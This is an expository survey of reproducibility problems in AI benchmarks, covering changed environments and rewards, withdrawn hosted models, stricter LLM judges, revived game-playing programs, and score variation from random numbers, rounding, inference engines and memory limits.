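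McLean and colleagues could not reproduce the results of PCGrad, a 2020 method that adjusts training when learning one task would interfere with another. PCGrad's developers had reported 90 per cent on MT10 and 70 per cent on MT50, but the rerun with V1 gave 70.5 and 45.8 per cent. McLean and colleagues suspect that PCGrad's developers used an even earlier version of Meta-World, which is no longer available. Another group had also obtained scores close to those of the rerun, which makes a mistake in the new code less likely. Even with these lower scores, PCGrad and Soft Modularization were the two best methods in the MT10 rerun, ahead of those from 2022 and 2024.

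No fixed correction can convert V1 scores into V2 scores, because the switch affects methods differently. On MT10, switching to V2 raised Soft Modularization's score by 13.5 points and PaCo's by 47.4. On ML10 and ML45, MAML did about equally well with V1 and V2 rewards, while RL² did much worse with V1. This is probably because RL² feeds the raw rewards into its network, and very large values make the network harder to train.

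McLean and colleagues partly blame the habit of copying scores from earlier papers. Rerunning an older method takes fairly little compute here, since their experiments took about six hours for MT10 and 25 hours for MT50 on a machine with one graphics processor. Researchers who do copy scores could prevent much of the confusion with a short note about the version. For example, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) stated in a footnote to *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* that they had used Meta-World v2 with the updated rewards.

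### Updates to StarCraft II and MuJoCo

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge uses a commercial computer game, StarCraft II. Several AI agents control the units of one army in a small battle, and the score is the percentage of battles they win. The publisher decides when to update the game, so the benchmark's developers cannot guarantee that the battles will stay the same.

In *HAVEN*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested their method on version 4.6.2 of the game, described version 4.10 as easier, and warned that results from different versions are not always comparable. A team that runs its new method on 4.10 but copies a rival's score from a paper that used 4.6.2 gives the new method an unfair advantage.

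The game version is only one of several reasons published scores differ. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) collected results from 75 papers on cooperating agents. Win rates for QMIX, the most popular method, varied widely on the same StarCraft maps. On the map MMM2, the game version and the length of training each explained some of the variation. But scores still differed between papers that used the same version and training length, even after Gorsane and colleagues accounted for the other details those papers reported.

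Training length has also changed. The most common choice in the 75 papers was 2 million steps, but recent papers often trained for much longer. A recent QMIX score may therefore be higher than an old one because of the game update, the extra training or both. To measure the effect of the update alone, researchers would have to train the same code for the same number of steps on both versions of the game.

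Some researchers also modify the benchmark themselves. Xu and colleagues report that the developers of the RODE method changed the StarCraft environment for their own method but not for the methods they compared it with. When Xu and colleagues ran RODE in the original environment, it brought little improvement. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but outsiders can check in the code whether two methods ran in the same environment.

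The problem in Gym involved MuJoCo, a physics engine used in many of its robot environments. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, warned against using MuJoCo 2.0 with any release of Gym up to at least 0.15.4. With that combination, Gym wrongly set the contact forces to zero in the data it gave to the learning program. These forces indicate how hard parts of the robot's body press against the ground or other objects, so the program lacked information it would have had with the older engine.

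Gym's version numbers did not indicate this fault, because an environment kept the same name whichever engine it ran on. Kuznetsov and colleagues used the v3 environments with MuJoCo 1.5, partly to keep their results comparable with earlier work. Comparability mattered because they took one competing method's scores from an earlier paper. They reported both the environment version and the engine version, which anyone repeating their tests needs.

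### An audit of 350 pairs of releases

These cases don't show how often a software update affects a benchmark, because researchers tend to write about the updates that caused trouble. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael looked for changes more systematically. Their September 2026 paper, *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, reports on 350 pairs of releases, covering eleven environments in Gym, its successor Gymnasium and the software that connects them to MuJoCo.

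They installed each release separately, started both members of a pair in exactly the same state and gave them the same sequence of actions. If neither the simulated physics nor the arithmetic has changed, every number in the two outputs should match to the last bit. The outputs matched for all 275 pairs from simple control tasks such as Acrobot, in which a program swings up a two-part pendulum.

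The other 75 pairs used MuJoCo. In four of the five MuJoCo environments, the outputs differed by at most 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, which Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael attribute to rounding. In the fifth, the inverted double pendulum, a program balances two linked poles on a cart. The outputs there differed by 0.045 to about 10 units in 13 pairs of releases, which at first looked like a major change in the physics.

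Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared the first step of each run to tell whether the model had changed or the results differed only by rounding. A new mass or length would normally produce a clear difference at that step, while rounding affects only the last digit. In all 13 pairs, the difference after one step was at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. It then grew about tenfold every 32 steps, because the double pendulum is chaotic and magnifies tiny differences. At that rate, a rounding difference reaches 0.045 after about 460 steps. Reacher, a robot arm that is not chaotic, showed no such growth over the same pairs of releases.

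They concluded that none of the 350 pairs showed a change in the simulated physics. To check that the comparison could detect such a change, they made two changes to Acrobot, and it detected both.

This is good evidence that routine updates to these environments rarely change the physics, but not that the same is true of all benchmarks. The number 350 also overstates how much independent evidence there is, since just six releases can form 15 pairs. The method does not cover walking and running robots, whose feet repeatedly hit the ground, so it was poorly suited to finding faults like the missing contact forces. A check of the physics also would not reveal a change like the one to Meta-World's rewards.

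The audit also suggests that a new software release alone is no reason to discard older scores. Maintainers could save a few short runs from each release and replay the same actions on the next one. If the results differ by more than rounding error at the first step, the environment needs a new version number. If they match, researchers only need to record which release they used.

### Silent changes in hosted models

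Researchers can keep a copy of an old simulator, but not of a model that runs only on a company's servers. They send requests to the model by name, and the company may change which model that name refers to without telling them.

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited an evaluation of eight language models that ran on one commercial service. The models had to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar sent identical requests several times and compared the resulting lists. The overlap between two lists was the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 across the models.

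The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. When Sarkar returned on 17 August, the service had withdrawn four of the eight models, so a full rerun was impossible. Sarkar also could not verify that the remaining names still referred to the same models, and an unannounced revision would have looked the same as ordinary variation between answers.

Researchers can sometimes distinguish a real change from the ordinary variation in a model's answers. Suppose a model's lists from June and August overlap by 0.4. That would suggest something had changed for mistral-large-3, whose repeated answers in the original study had an average overlap of 0.80, but it would be normal for gpt-oss:120b, whose average was 0.39. This check requires several saved answers to the same prompt from the first date, because ordinary variation can't be measured from a single answer. It also can't show whether the company changed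 the model or only the software and hardware that run it.

*CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reran benchmarks that test how language models respond to people seeking emotional support. A second language model, the judge, scores each response for qualities such as empathy and safety. On CounselBench, most new scores were within 0.05 of the originals. On MentalBench, the scores were nearly identical to the originals when the rerun used the same judge, GPT-4o, and the same tested model.

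However, some MentalBench scores for two other models, DeepSeek-LLaMA and Qwen-3, shifted by more than one point. Sprigler and colleagues think this is probably because the versions now available behave differently from those in the original study. They ran all the open models on their own machines, so the shift is not clear evidence that a host silently changed a model. A different release could explain it, but so could different settings or software.

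### A stricter judge

The evidence about changing judges is stronger, because Sprigler and colleagues changed only the judge. The original judges for a third benchmark, MentalChat16K, were no longer available, so they replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had the new judges score identical responses. Both new judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure. The drops were largest for active listening, empathy and holistic understanding, and smaller for safety and open-mindedness.

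A stricter judge can make a better system look worse. Suppose an old system scored 8.0 with the old judge and a new system scores 7.8 with the new one. If the new judge would have given the old system 7.5, the new system is ahead. As with a changed scoring rule, researchers can regrade the old system's saved responses with the new judge, even if the old system is no longer available.

Regrading makes the scores comparable, although the ranking may still depend on the judge. Sprigler and colleagues graded the same responses with three sets of judges and criteria, one from each benchmark. For ten models on MentalChat16K, the best and worst models were the same under all three sets, but several in the middle changed places. On MentalBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first under two sets and third under the other. These results suggest that large differences between models are more likely than small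 ones to remain when the judge changes, but they do not isolate the judge's effect because the criteria also differed.

### Recording the whole setup

Version numbers help only if they cover everything that affects the score. For a Meta-World result, this means at least the set of tasks, the set of rewards, the software release and the version of MuJoCo. Few researchers will reliably record all of this by hand, so some developers have built tools that do it automatically.

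Minari, from the Farama Foundation, which also maintains Gymnasium, is designed for offline reinforcement learning (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026). In this approach, a program learns from recordings of earlier attempts and then has to perform in the environment itself. It may therefore train on recordings from one version of the environment and be tested in another. A different time limit or simulator version is enough to make the scores incomparable, and the recorded actions and rewards don't reveal the mismatch.

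Minari stores a specification of the environment with each dataset, including any added code that changed the environment's behaviour. It also saves the random seed for each episode. The creator of a dataset can list the exact versions of the software packages it requires. When another researcher rebuilds the environment, Minari compares the installed packages with that list. This check depends on the list being complete and correct, and the listed versions are useful only as long as people can still install them.

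D4RL, the most widely used collection of offline datasets, depends on old versions of Gym and MuJoCo. Its creators did not store all the settings with the data, and Minari can't recover those that nobody recorded. Younis and colleagues regenerated the data for D4RL's tasks with current software, following the original procedures, but the new data is not identical to the old. Researchers can now regenerate the new datasets, but scores on them may not be comparable with the many published D4RL scores.

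The scale of a score can change too. Scores on these datasets are usually set so that random play gets 0 and an expert program gets 100. Minari's MuJoCo datasets use stronger experts than D4RL's did, with raw scores 1.34 times as high for a running robot called HalfCheetah and 1.49 times as high for a walking one called Walker2d. If random play scores roughly nothing, a program that scores 100 on D4RL's scale would score about 75 on Minari's for HalfCheetah and 67 for Walker2d. Younis and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores on the two scales.

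### The case against freezing a benchmark

If a benchmark never changes, its mistakes are never fixed. On some Meta-World tasks, a program that maximised its V1 rewards would still hardly ever succeed. With V2, a standard learning method reached a success rate of roughly 90 per cent on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Requiring everyone to stay with V1 would have kept new scores comparable with old ones but left researchers with a worse benchmark.

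Errors can also survive many updates because nobody notices them. In Reacher, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that the program receives the angles of the arm's joints from the end of each simulation step but the position of its fingertip from slightly earlier. The flaw was present in all six installations they tested and in both versions of Reacher. The mismatch is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect scores, and one extra function call removes it.

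Even a benchmark without errors becomes less useful as systems improve. Gorsane and colleagues report that by 2021 the best published win rates were at or near 100 per cent on most of the 14 popular StarCraft maps they examined. Freezing those maps keeps the old results checkable but leaves little room for a better method to score higher.

These reasons justify publishing a corrected version, but not deleting the old one. McLean and colleagues kept both sets of Meta-World rewards, let users choose between them, and decided against adding a third. Researchers can use V1 to check an old claim and V2 for new work. The two sets also test somewhat different abilities, since a method that does well with V1 can cope with rewards of very different sizes.

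If a benchmark has several versions, someone has to maintain them all, and fewer results are directly comparable when researchers use different ones. A new version is therefore worthwhile only when the correction could change scores or conclusions, as it did in Meta-World but would not in Reacher. When maintainers release one, they can run several established methods on both the old and new versions to see whether the correction changes only the level of the scores or also which method scores highest.

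## Software that is missing or no longer runs

Keeping an old version of a benchmark helps only if other researchers can get it and run it, and often they can't. The developers may never have released their code, or a company may have shut down a model that ran on its servers. Some code is public, but nobody outside the original team can get it to work. Sometimes the software still exists, but the team has thrown away the records of its runs.

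Which of these is missing determines what a later researcher can still find out. The table applies each case to the program that won 63 of 100 games of breakthrough.

| Situation | What a later researcher can still do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The team never released the program | Write a new program from the published description and see whether it is also strong | Whether the original program really won 63 games |
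| The owner has withdrawn the program | Study any games that people saved | How the program would play against a new opponent |
| The program is public but doesn't run | Read the code for settings and mistakes, and try to repair it | Any new score, until a repair succeeds |
| The team discarded the records of the 100 games | Play another 100 games, if the software still works | What happened in the original games, such as how many the opponent lost on time |

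### GDL reasoners that nobody compared

In their 2020 survey of about fifteen years of general game playing research, Kowalski and Szykuła reviewed nine papers on making GDL reasoners faster. They found almost no direct comparisons with earlier reasoners, although a claim of greater speed should be tested against the best of them. Most of the papers reported the speedup over Prolog, the general-purpose logic language behind the standard, slow reasoners, but not all with the same Prolog system. One paper timed 19 games without any comparison. Another was meant to compare existing reasoners, but it mainly tested two competition programs, CadiaPlayer and Fluxplayer, and included none of the reasoners from the earlier papers.

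Suppose reasoner A is 20 times as fast as one Prolog system, and reasoner B is 30 times as fast as another. If neither reasoner is public, a later researcher can only estimate which is faster by timing both Prolog systems on the same game description. The estimate also requires a game that both papers tested. Tic-tac-toe is supposedly the one game common to all nine papers, but it is missing from Kowalski and Szykuła's summary of one of them. It is also too small a game to indicate much about a reasoner's speed on chess.

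Most of the reasoners were never made public. Kowalski and Szykuła attribute this partly to the annual competition, where a faster reasoner was an advantage, and partly to researchers' reluctance to share messy code. Running an open-source project was also somewhat harder then. GGP Base, which became the most widely used one in the field, started only in late 2013.

A few programs, including CadiaPlayer and a system called Toss, were public for years, but other researchers did not test against them. Kowalski and Szykuła explain that such programs are very complex and that their developers rarely designed them for others to use. Some were built for particular hardware or a particular network. In the Stanford competition, each team ran its player on its own machines and received messages over the internet, so a laptop could face a cluster of computers. To time only CadiaPlayer's reasoner, a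 researcher would have to get the whole program working and then make it use the same search method as the program it was being compared with.

The survey shows that researchers left these programs unused, but it doesn't show that anyone tried to run them and failed. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on the authors' experience in the field. They recommend publishing a complete list of the other software a program needs, or a Dockerfile, a script that automatically rebuilds the whole software setup.

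Asking the developers for the software can also work. Kowalski and Szykuła got the code for a GDL propositional network from Chiara Sironi, who also helped them use it. This depends on the developers being reachable and willing. The RBG team had asked for the unreleased version of Ludii and did not get it.

### Letting the organisers run the code

Entrants to the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), launched in 2014, write their agents in Java or Python to a fixed format and submit the source code. The competition's system then runs and scores each agent, so an agent that only its author can run will not get a score. The organisers also keep the code they tested, so they can run it again against a later entry.

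The framework is open source, and there is one official collection of games, each with its own label. The organisers correct a game's rules when necessary, so comparing results between years still requires knowing which version of the game was used. Entrants do not have to publish their agents, so an outsider can see how an agent scored on each set of games but may be unable to rerun it. Kowalski and Szykuła consider the arrangement still far from ideal.

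It also restricts what people can enter, since a team with a fast reasoner in C++ would have to rewrite it. The point of Stanford's competition was for programs to work from a game's rules, but GVGAI agents do not read the rules, because the framework gives them a program that simulates the effects of their moves.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Old code can be easier to revive than recent code if each program is small and has a simple task. Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, held around 1980, strongly influenced research on cooperation. In each round, two programs choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both tournaments.

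In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that the code of Axelrod's first tournament is lost and only his published account of its 14 entries remains. All 63 programs from the second tournament survive in a Fortran file on a University of Michigan website, but the final version of the code that ran that tournament is missing.

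To get the 63 programs running again, Knight and colleagues removed the web formatting from the file and made the few changes that modern compilers required. They then wrote an adapter that connects the programs to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library that runs the matches, keeps the history, and calls the original Fortran code to get each player's move. Using the original code avoided the risk of introducing errors by rewriting the players from descriptions. For several players, the code is the only description that exists.

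The published account omits one match length and the random seed. Axelrod wrote that each pair of programs played five matches but listed only four lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308 moves). He gave an average of 151 moves, so the five lengths must add up to 755, and the missing one is 156. The seed can't be recovered this way. Some of the programs make random choices, so Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times to see how much the results varied.

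Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of these tournaments. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31 per cent. Axelrod's main result therefore holds up, but with different random numbers another program could easily have won. Forty of the 63 programs ranked differently than in the original, mostly by one to three places.

Champion, a program named after its author, fell from second place to twelfth in the reproduction. Knight and colleagues found that it did not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves at the start of a match, so the count could carry over from the previous opponent. They fixed the bug but don't know whether it affected the original tournament. Luck is unlikely to explain Champion's original second place, because it outperformed the new second- and third-placed programs in only one of the 25,000 runs. Axelrod may have used a modified version of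 Champion, or an older compiler may have treated the code differently. The original tournament code might have shown why the results differ, but it is missing.

With working programs, Knight and colleagues could also run experiments that Axelrod never did. When they reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, Borufsen's program finished tenth among the original entries, ahead of Tit for Tat. When they added 209 newer strategies from the library, it finished 16th out of 272, the highest of the original entries. Anyone trying this with the first tournament would have to rewrite its entries and could not compare the new versions with the originals.

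### Rebuilding AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to choose a move. DeepMind trained the network on the results of these games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind reported that AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. DeepMind described the method but released neither the code nor the trained networks.

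Tian, Ma and colleagues rebuilt AlphaZero for Go at Facebook and described the work in *ELF OpenGo* (2019). DeepMind's papers left out several settings, including how strongly the search should favour unexplored moves and how many recent games AlphaZero kept for training. They also omitted the virtual loss constant, which stops parallel parts of the search from all examining the same move. Tian and colleagues set it to 1. When they lowered it to 0.1 in play, the program won only 22 per cent of games against the version with 1. A team that guessed badly could have ended up with a much weaker program and wrongly blamed the method.

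The amount of computation required was another obstacle. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 graphics processors for self-play, and their main training run took about 16 days. In his slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian estimates that a single graphics processor would have needed 15.5 years to play the 4.9 million training games behind the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

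An early prototype of the Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It used one graphics processor and less than 50 seconds per move, while the professionals had unlimited time. But Tian and colleagues changed the code during training, and they acknowledge that the prototype is not reproducible. Tian later advised researchers to record the exact commands and code version for each run and to save the raw logs.

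The final model came from a documented training run. It was about 150 Elo rating points stronger than the prototype, which corresponds to winning roughly 70 per cent of games against it. The paper reports no games between the final model and professionals, so its superhuman strength is an inference from its results against the prototype. The inference is reasonable, and others can check part of it because both models are public.

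ELF OpenGo confirmed that the published method, with its gaps filled in, can reach superhuman strength at Go without any human games. It also supported DeepMind's claim that AlphaZero learned faster than AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues trained a small network with each method for 12 hours, and the network trained with AlphaZero's method beat the other 100 games to none. They called ELF OpenGo and AlphaZero "arguably comparable", but could not establish whether ELF OpenGo was as strong because they had no copy of AlphaZero to play against. They did not test chess or shogi.

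*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) describes how the Leela Chess Zero project spread self-play chess games across volunteers' computers. After several months the program reached grandmaster level, and in February 2019 it won a cup competition between leading chess programs. Tanksley and Wunsch argue that this is stronger confirmation than shared code would have provided, because it "leaves no question of the efficacy of the original contribution".

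This is a good argument about the method, because a success with newly written code can't come from a bug or hidden trick in DeepMind's code. But to verify the 28 wins against Stockfish, or any other specific score, researchers would need AlphaZero itself. The rebuilt systems also weren't fully independent of each other. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Leela Zero, the Go project that inspired Leela Chess Zero, sometimes trained on data from ELF OpenGo.

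The same paper introduced another Go program, KataGo, which could be tested directly against ELF OpenGo because ELF OpenGo's network was public. Outside developers could not test their programs against AlphaZero this way. In one 400-game match with nine seconds per move, KataGo won 246 games, a lead of 81 ± 36 Elo points.

### Hosted models that companies withdraw

AlphaZero was never available to outsiders, but researchers can publish results on a hosted language model and then lose access to it. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its code-writing model, three days later. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints with Codex in their abstracts. It argued that such research requires the exact model. If a newer model gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the models differ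 or the original paper was wrong.

After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, for a limited and unspecified time. The main Codex model stayed available to some users for months after the original deadline, but researchers had no way to plan for this. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a brief failure on 2 June, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model a second time with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024.

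OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal compliance. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which are due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027, and its schedule gives no reason for the shorter notice. A developer objected on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Several results in earlier sections involve GPT-4o, including the disputed ranking on τ-bench and the MentalBench rerun that used it as a judge. After the shutdown, researchers will not be able to repeat those runs through OpenAI's standard service,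 though OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through its sales team.

Test code and prompts can disappear along with the model. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026, together with a feature that stored reusable prompts. Anyone who kept them only on those services needed to copy them elsewhere before then.

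Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. Anthropic named lost research as one drawback of retiring models, but said that the cost of keeping them publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

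Stored weights make a future rerun possible, but outsiders can't use them unless Anthropic restores access. It has done this for Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the model remains available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service. Researchers must apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models.

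Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before public models are retired. An older version of *Model Deprecations* set the standard notice at six months and guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least one year. Google describes its retired models as permanently deactivated.

Even six months is a short time for reproducing research. One team may be able to finish a study in that time, but another must wait for the paper, notice a problem and then set up its own test. AI Snake Oil recommended open models such as BLOOM because researchers can keep their own copies. This solves the problem of withdrawal, but a result from an open model is not evidence about a closed one.

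### Discarded run records

Once a hosted model is gone, its saved outputs are the only direct evidence of how it behaved. Many teams score each run once and then discard the details. Masters and colleagues use "rollout" to mean the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including what the agent saw, what it did and how the attempt ended. They consider unsaved rollouts lost in practice, even if the model still exists.

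Version drift can alter the agent's behaviour before anyone repeats the test. Repeating it can also be expensive. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating leading models has risen between 3 and 18 times per year. They are right about hosted models, but a small open model with a saved software setup may be cheap to rerun. Even then, if the agent's choices are partly random, the rerun will produce new attempts rather than the ones behind the published score.

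According to Masters and colleagues, researchers working with SWE-bench repeatedly rebuilt the test software and generated new runs to study questions such as data contamination and why agents fail. With full records from earlier studies, they could have answered some of these questions without running an agent.

Researchers can use even partial records to answer questions that the original team did not ask. COPRA is an agent that searches for formal proofs, and its developers released selected logs from miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems. Masters and colleagues found in these logs that longer searches were less likely to end in a proof, a pattern they could not have seen from the published success rate alone. An agent spends more time on harder problems, so the pattern doesn't show that searching longer is harmful, and it may not hold in the unreleased logs.

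## Variation that remains when everything is shared

A team can have the original code, inputs, settings and model and still get a different score. Random numbers can cause this, as can rounding errors and other work running on the same computer.

The result of such a test is repeatable if two sets of runs with the same setup give scores with about the same average and spread. Comparing one rerun with one published score makes little sense. Suppose the breakthrough team runs its 100-game test 20 times and wins between 54 and 71 games each time, with an average of 63. A second set of 20 runs with an average of 62 and a similar spread would agree with the first. If the program won exactly 63 games in every run, the average would match but the spread would not, which would suggest that someone had fixed the random numbers.

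### Random numbers and extra cores in speed tests

Speed tests based on random playouts average over so many games that luck hardly matters, but generating the random numbers takes time. In their June 2020 comparison of RBG with other systems, Kowalski and colleagues timed the same reasoners with three ways of picking a random move. Each combines a random number generator with a procedure that uses the number to choose a legal move. The table shows playouts per second for RBG and for programs written by hand for a single game.

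| Game | Program | C++ default | Java method | Lemire's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | RBG | 43,575 | 42,738 | 34,917 |
| Breakthrough | Hand-written | 157,332 | 182,547 | 144,175 |
| Connect-4 | RBG | 804,326 | 1,052,897 | 1,075,988 |
| Connect-4 | Hand-written | 2,139,403 | 4,230,855 | 4,965,320 |
| English draughts | RBG | 56,269 | 58,615 | 59,044 |
| English draughts | Hand-written | 188,143 | 249,169 | 251,900 |
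| Reversi | RBG | 13,910 | 13,961 | 14,140 |
| Reversi | Hand-written | 182,228 | 213,313 | 219,012 |

With Lemire's method, the hand-written Connect-4 program went from 2.1 to 5.0 million playouts per second with no change to its code for the rules. The time per game fell from 0.47 to 0.20 microseconds, so picking random moves had taken more than half of the original time. RBG needs about 70 microseconds per game of reversi, and the same change made it less than 2 per cent faster. Breakthrough became slower, and Kowalski and colleagues do not explain why.

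The choice of random number generation method can distort a comparison between systems. Ai Ai, which uses Java's generator, completed 1,315,457 games of Connect-4 per second, 64 per cent more than RBG with its default method but only 25 per cent more than RBG with the Java method.

Extra processor cores can also distort a speed test. Java often reclaims unused memory on separate threads, which the operating system can run on other cores. If this work takes up 30 per cent of a second core, a test meant to use one core has used 1.3 cores.

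The Linux command `taskset` prevents this by keeping the whole program on one core. Kowalski and Szykuła found that this restriction slows some Java programs but speeds up others, possibly because Java uses a simpler memory manager when only one core is available. They therefore recommend reporting whether a test used the restriction.

Some programs also behave differently each time they start. The GDL reasoner builds a different propositional network each time, so Kowalski and colleagues averaged ten runs. They timed RBG and Ludii for one minute each. These timings are enough to show that one system is six times as fast as another, but not that it is 2 per cent faster.

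### Sampling and rounding in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random using those probabilities. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

In practice the answers often differ because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 1, numbers in this format are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result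 rounds back to 1, and it does so again after adding 0.0027.

A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and how it does so can depend on the processor model, the number of processors and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The resulting rounding errors are small, but they can change which token is most probable when the probabilities are close. In one run that Yuan and colleagues recorded, "know" was more probable than "have", by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text and may reach a different answer.

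Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, had scores on a mathematics contest with a standard deviation of 9.15 points, equivalent to fewer than three of the contest's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points, but 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the memory and time required.

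Users of a hosted model can't control the batch size, which changes with the number of requests from other users. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that these changes are the main reason hosted models' outputs vary at temperature 0. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), special software can produce identical outputs whatever the batch size, but it has drawbacks.

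Small differences can grow when a model works as an agent, because each action affects what it sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two agent programs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each setup ten times. The best and worst scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. In one run it then searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

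Setting the temperature to 0 for repeatability can also lower a score. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4 per cent at temperature 0 in the same agent program.

Scores on individual tasks can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, reports that one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the testers reset the software to an identical state before each run.

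### The software that runs the model

Researchers who run a model on their own machines use an inference engine, which loads the model and produces its tokens. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five models on six engines with the same hardware and prompts, at temperature 0 and with one request at a time. They repeated every test with 12 random seeds. Most combinations gave the same score all 12 times, but scores differed between engines. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5 per cent with the transformers engine and 61.9 per cent with Ollama.

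Hidden defaults explain much of this 16.6-point gap. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of the prompt and penalised the model for repeating tokens. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7 points. Researchers can correct such differences, like the unstated settings described earlier, once they know about them.

Differences in rounding are harder to remove. Many engines save time by reusing calculations from earlier prompts, which changes the order of later additions and therefore how they round. Turning off this reuse raised the same model's score on the 198 questions of GPQA by 3.5 points with Ollama, but lowered it by 0.5 points with llama.cpp. Pape and colleagues found that no optimisation of this kind consistently helped or harmed scores.

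Readers often can't tell which engine a paper used. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran models locally but provided no code. Only 36 per cent of these papers named the engine.

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026), Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the software from that of random sampling by running three small models through five inference frameworks on six benchmarks. The variance between frameworks was 0.00074 at temperature 0, 0.00112 with random sampling under matched settings, and 0.00190 with each framework's default settings. They therefore attribute about 39 per cent of the variance under default settings to the frameworks themselves.

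That percentage is only a rough guide. It assumes that the sources of variation add up, and the standard deviations in the same table should be the square roots of the variances but are not. The percentage also includes effects other than rounding, because Ollama used a converted copy of each model and LangChain handled the prompts differently. The remaining 61 per cent is not all due to chance. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens, three other frameworks stopped after 20, and Ollama had no limit, so some frameworks could cut off an answer that another would finish.

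The effect also depended on the model. At temperature 0, switching from the reference framework to Ollama changed Llama-3.2-1B's scores by 5.5 points on average and Gemma-3-1B's by 1.0 point.

### Memory limits in coding tests

A coding agent's score also depends on the computer where it runs its programs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that Anthropic followed these recommendations, but its scores still did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed short overruns.

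Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent of tasks but did not clearly change the score, because the agent would have failed most of the affected tasks anyway.

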